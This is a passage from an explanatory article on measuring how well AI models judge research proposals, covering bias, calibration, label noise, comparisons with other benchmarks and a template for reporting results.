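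Baig and colleagues suspected that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. The researchers and the models had the same scoring guide, with instructions to judge the idea itself. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs and did not change on the rest. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence of a bias, although its size is uncertain with only 18 pairs.

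The models also seem to have information about the researchers' labels that they don't use when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel or easier to carry out. The models' own preferences correlated strongly with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty had almost no connection with their preferences, yet correlated better with the labels (0.36 to 0.51).

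For comparison, an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.20. Asking a model which proposal was more novel would have predicted these labels better than asking it which one the researcher preferred. But this result may reflect the taste of the two researchers who supplied most of the labels.

### What the accuracies leave out

Every model gave a probability that the researcher preferred the first proposal, and Baig and colleagues turned these probabilities into choices before scoring them. The accuracies therefore don't measure how good the probabilities were. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 60% has a log-loss of 0.971 bits. If it always gives 80% instead, its log-loss is 1.122 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always giving 50%. Turning the probabilities into choices may also have discarded information.

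Anyone who wants a proper score in bits should ask for three things:

- **The stated probability for every pair.** With these, a scorer can calculate log-loss, fit a recalibration rule on some proposals and test it on others.
- **The answers in both orders.** Swapping the proposals moved the probabilities of Qwen3.7-Max, an Alibaba model, by 25 percentage points on average. Repeating the question in the *same* order moved them by 16, so part of this was ordinary randomness. For Fable 5 both figures were 4. An average over the two orders hides these differences.
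- **Every researcher's scores, not just the chosen label.** They would allow a separate error rate for each researcher, and would show whether a model predicts researchers in general or one person.

The last point matters most when models have seen examples of the researchers' earlier judgements. With such examples and the scoring guide, Kimi K3 reached 66% accuracy, the highest in the tests of these prompts and equivalent to 0.075 bits. But when Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations, they found many simple rules about individual tastes, such as that one researcher tended to mark down ideas that relied on synthetic data. Such a rule gives information about that researcher's labels, but perhaps none about which research is worth doing.

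A scorer should also check how missing answers were handled. Fable 5 refused some questions, and Baig and colleagues filled the gaps with its answer when the pair was in the other order, its answer with less reasoning or, failing those, the answer of a different model, Opus 4.8. This affected 9 of the 184 combinations of pair and prompt. The result is so close to chance that even a few substituted answers could matter.

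Baig and colleagues offer the benchmark and the researchers' ratings to AI safety researchers on request, so others could do much of this analysis.

### How other benchmarks score such answers

Two weeks before TASTE appeared, Anthropic published an index of how well models reason about questions that experiments can't settle. It does not use mutual information. As Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, explain, the index is a weighted average of three tests, which handle the lack of a known answer differently:

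- **LMCA (60%)** asks models to rate 1,461 arguments against positions in subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and compares their ratings with those of experts.
- **ACCoRD (20%)** checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For instance, it should not give "A and B" a higher probability than "A".
- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, with answers that a second expert has checked.

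According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts'. Neither correlation nor mutual information penalizes a judge for being consistently one point too harsh, but only correlation is negative when a judge's ratings run opposite to the experts', so it avoids the problem of Gemini's 41%. ACCoRD needs no expert ratings, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

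The index also accounts for label noise more carefully than a comparison with human agreement would. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. If that model scored 100 on the other two tests, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. If each rating were the true quality plus independent noise, a ceiling of 0.85 on LMCA would mean that two experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.85² = 0.72, so the best possible score is well above the agreement between two people, as with TASTE.

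Anthropic's Opus 5 led the index with 73.6 (± 2.1) but scored 51% on TASTE. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ and one person rated nearly all the LMCA arguments.

Some research judgement can be scored without asking for opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives models a fixed research problem, lets them design a series of experiments, and measures the results. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same result. The test replaces the doubtful label with a measurement, but it leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of what the TASTE researchers were judging.

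### A template for reporting the result

The right-hand column fills in the template for Fable 5 on TASTE.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the label records | One researcher's preference, held with strong confidence after discussion |
| Number of cases, and what they share | 92 pairs from 50 proposals; two researchers supplied 65 of the labels |
| Entropy of the label | 1 bit |
| Accuracy and direction | 60%, above chance |
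| Measured information | 0.029 bits, or 0.021 after subtracting the small-sample bias |
| Comparison with chance | 1 useless model in 20 would exceed 0.030 bits; best of 19 models tested |
| Label error rate and its source | About 13%, from 77% agreement, assuming independent and equal errors |
| Information ceiling | 0.44 bits; 0.31 to 0.53 for agreement of 70% to 82% |
| Score corrected for label error | 64% accuracy, or 0.054 bits about the truth |
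| Log-loss and miscalibration | Not published |
| Known biases | 69% on pairs from different questions but 31% on pairs from the same question, when the model sees the questions |
| Missing answers | 9 of 184 filled in by a fixed rule |
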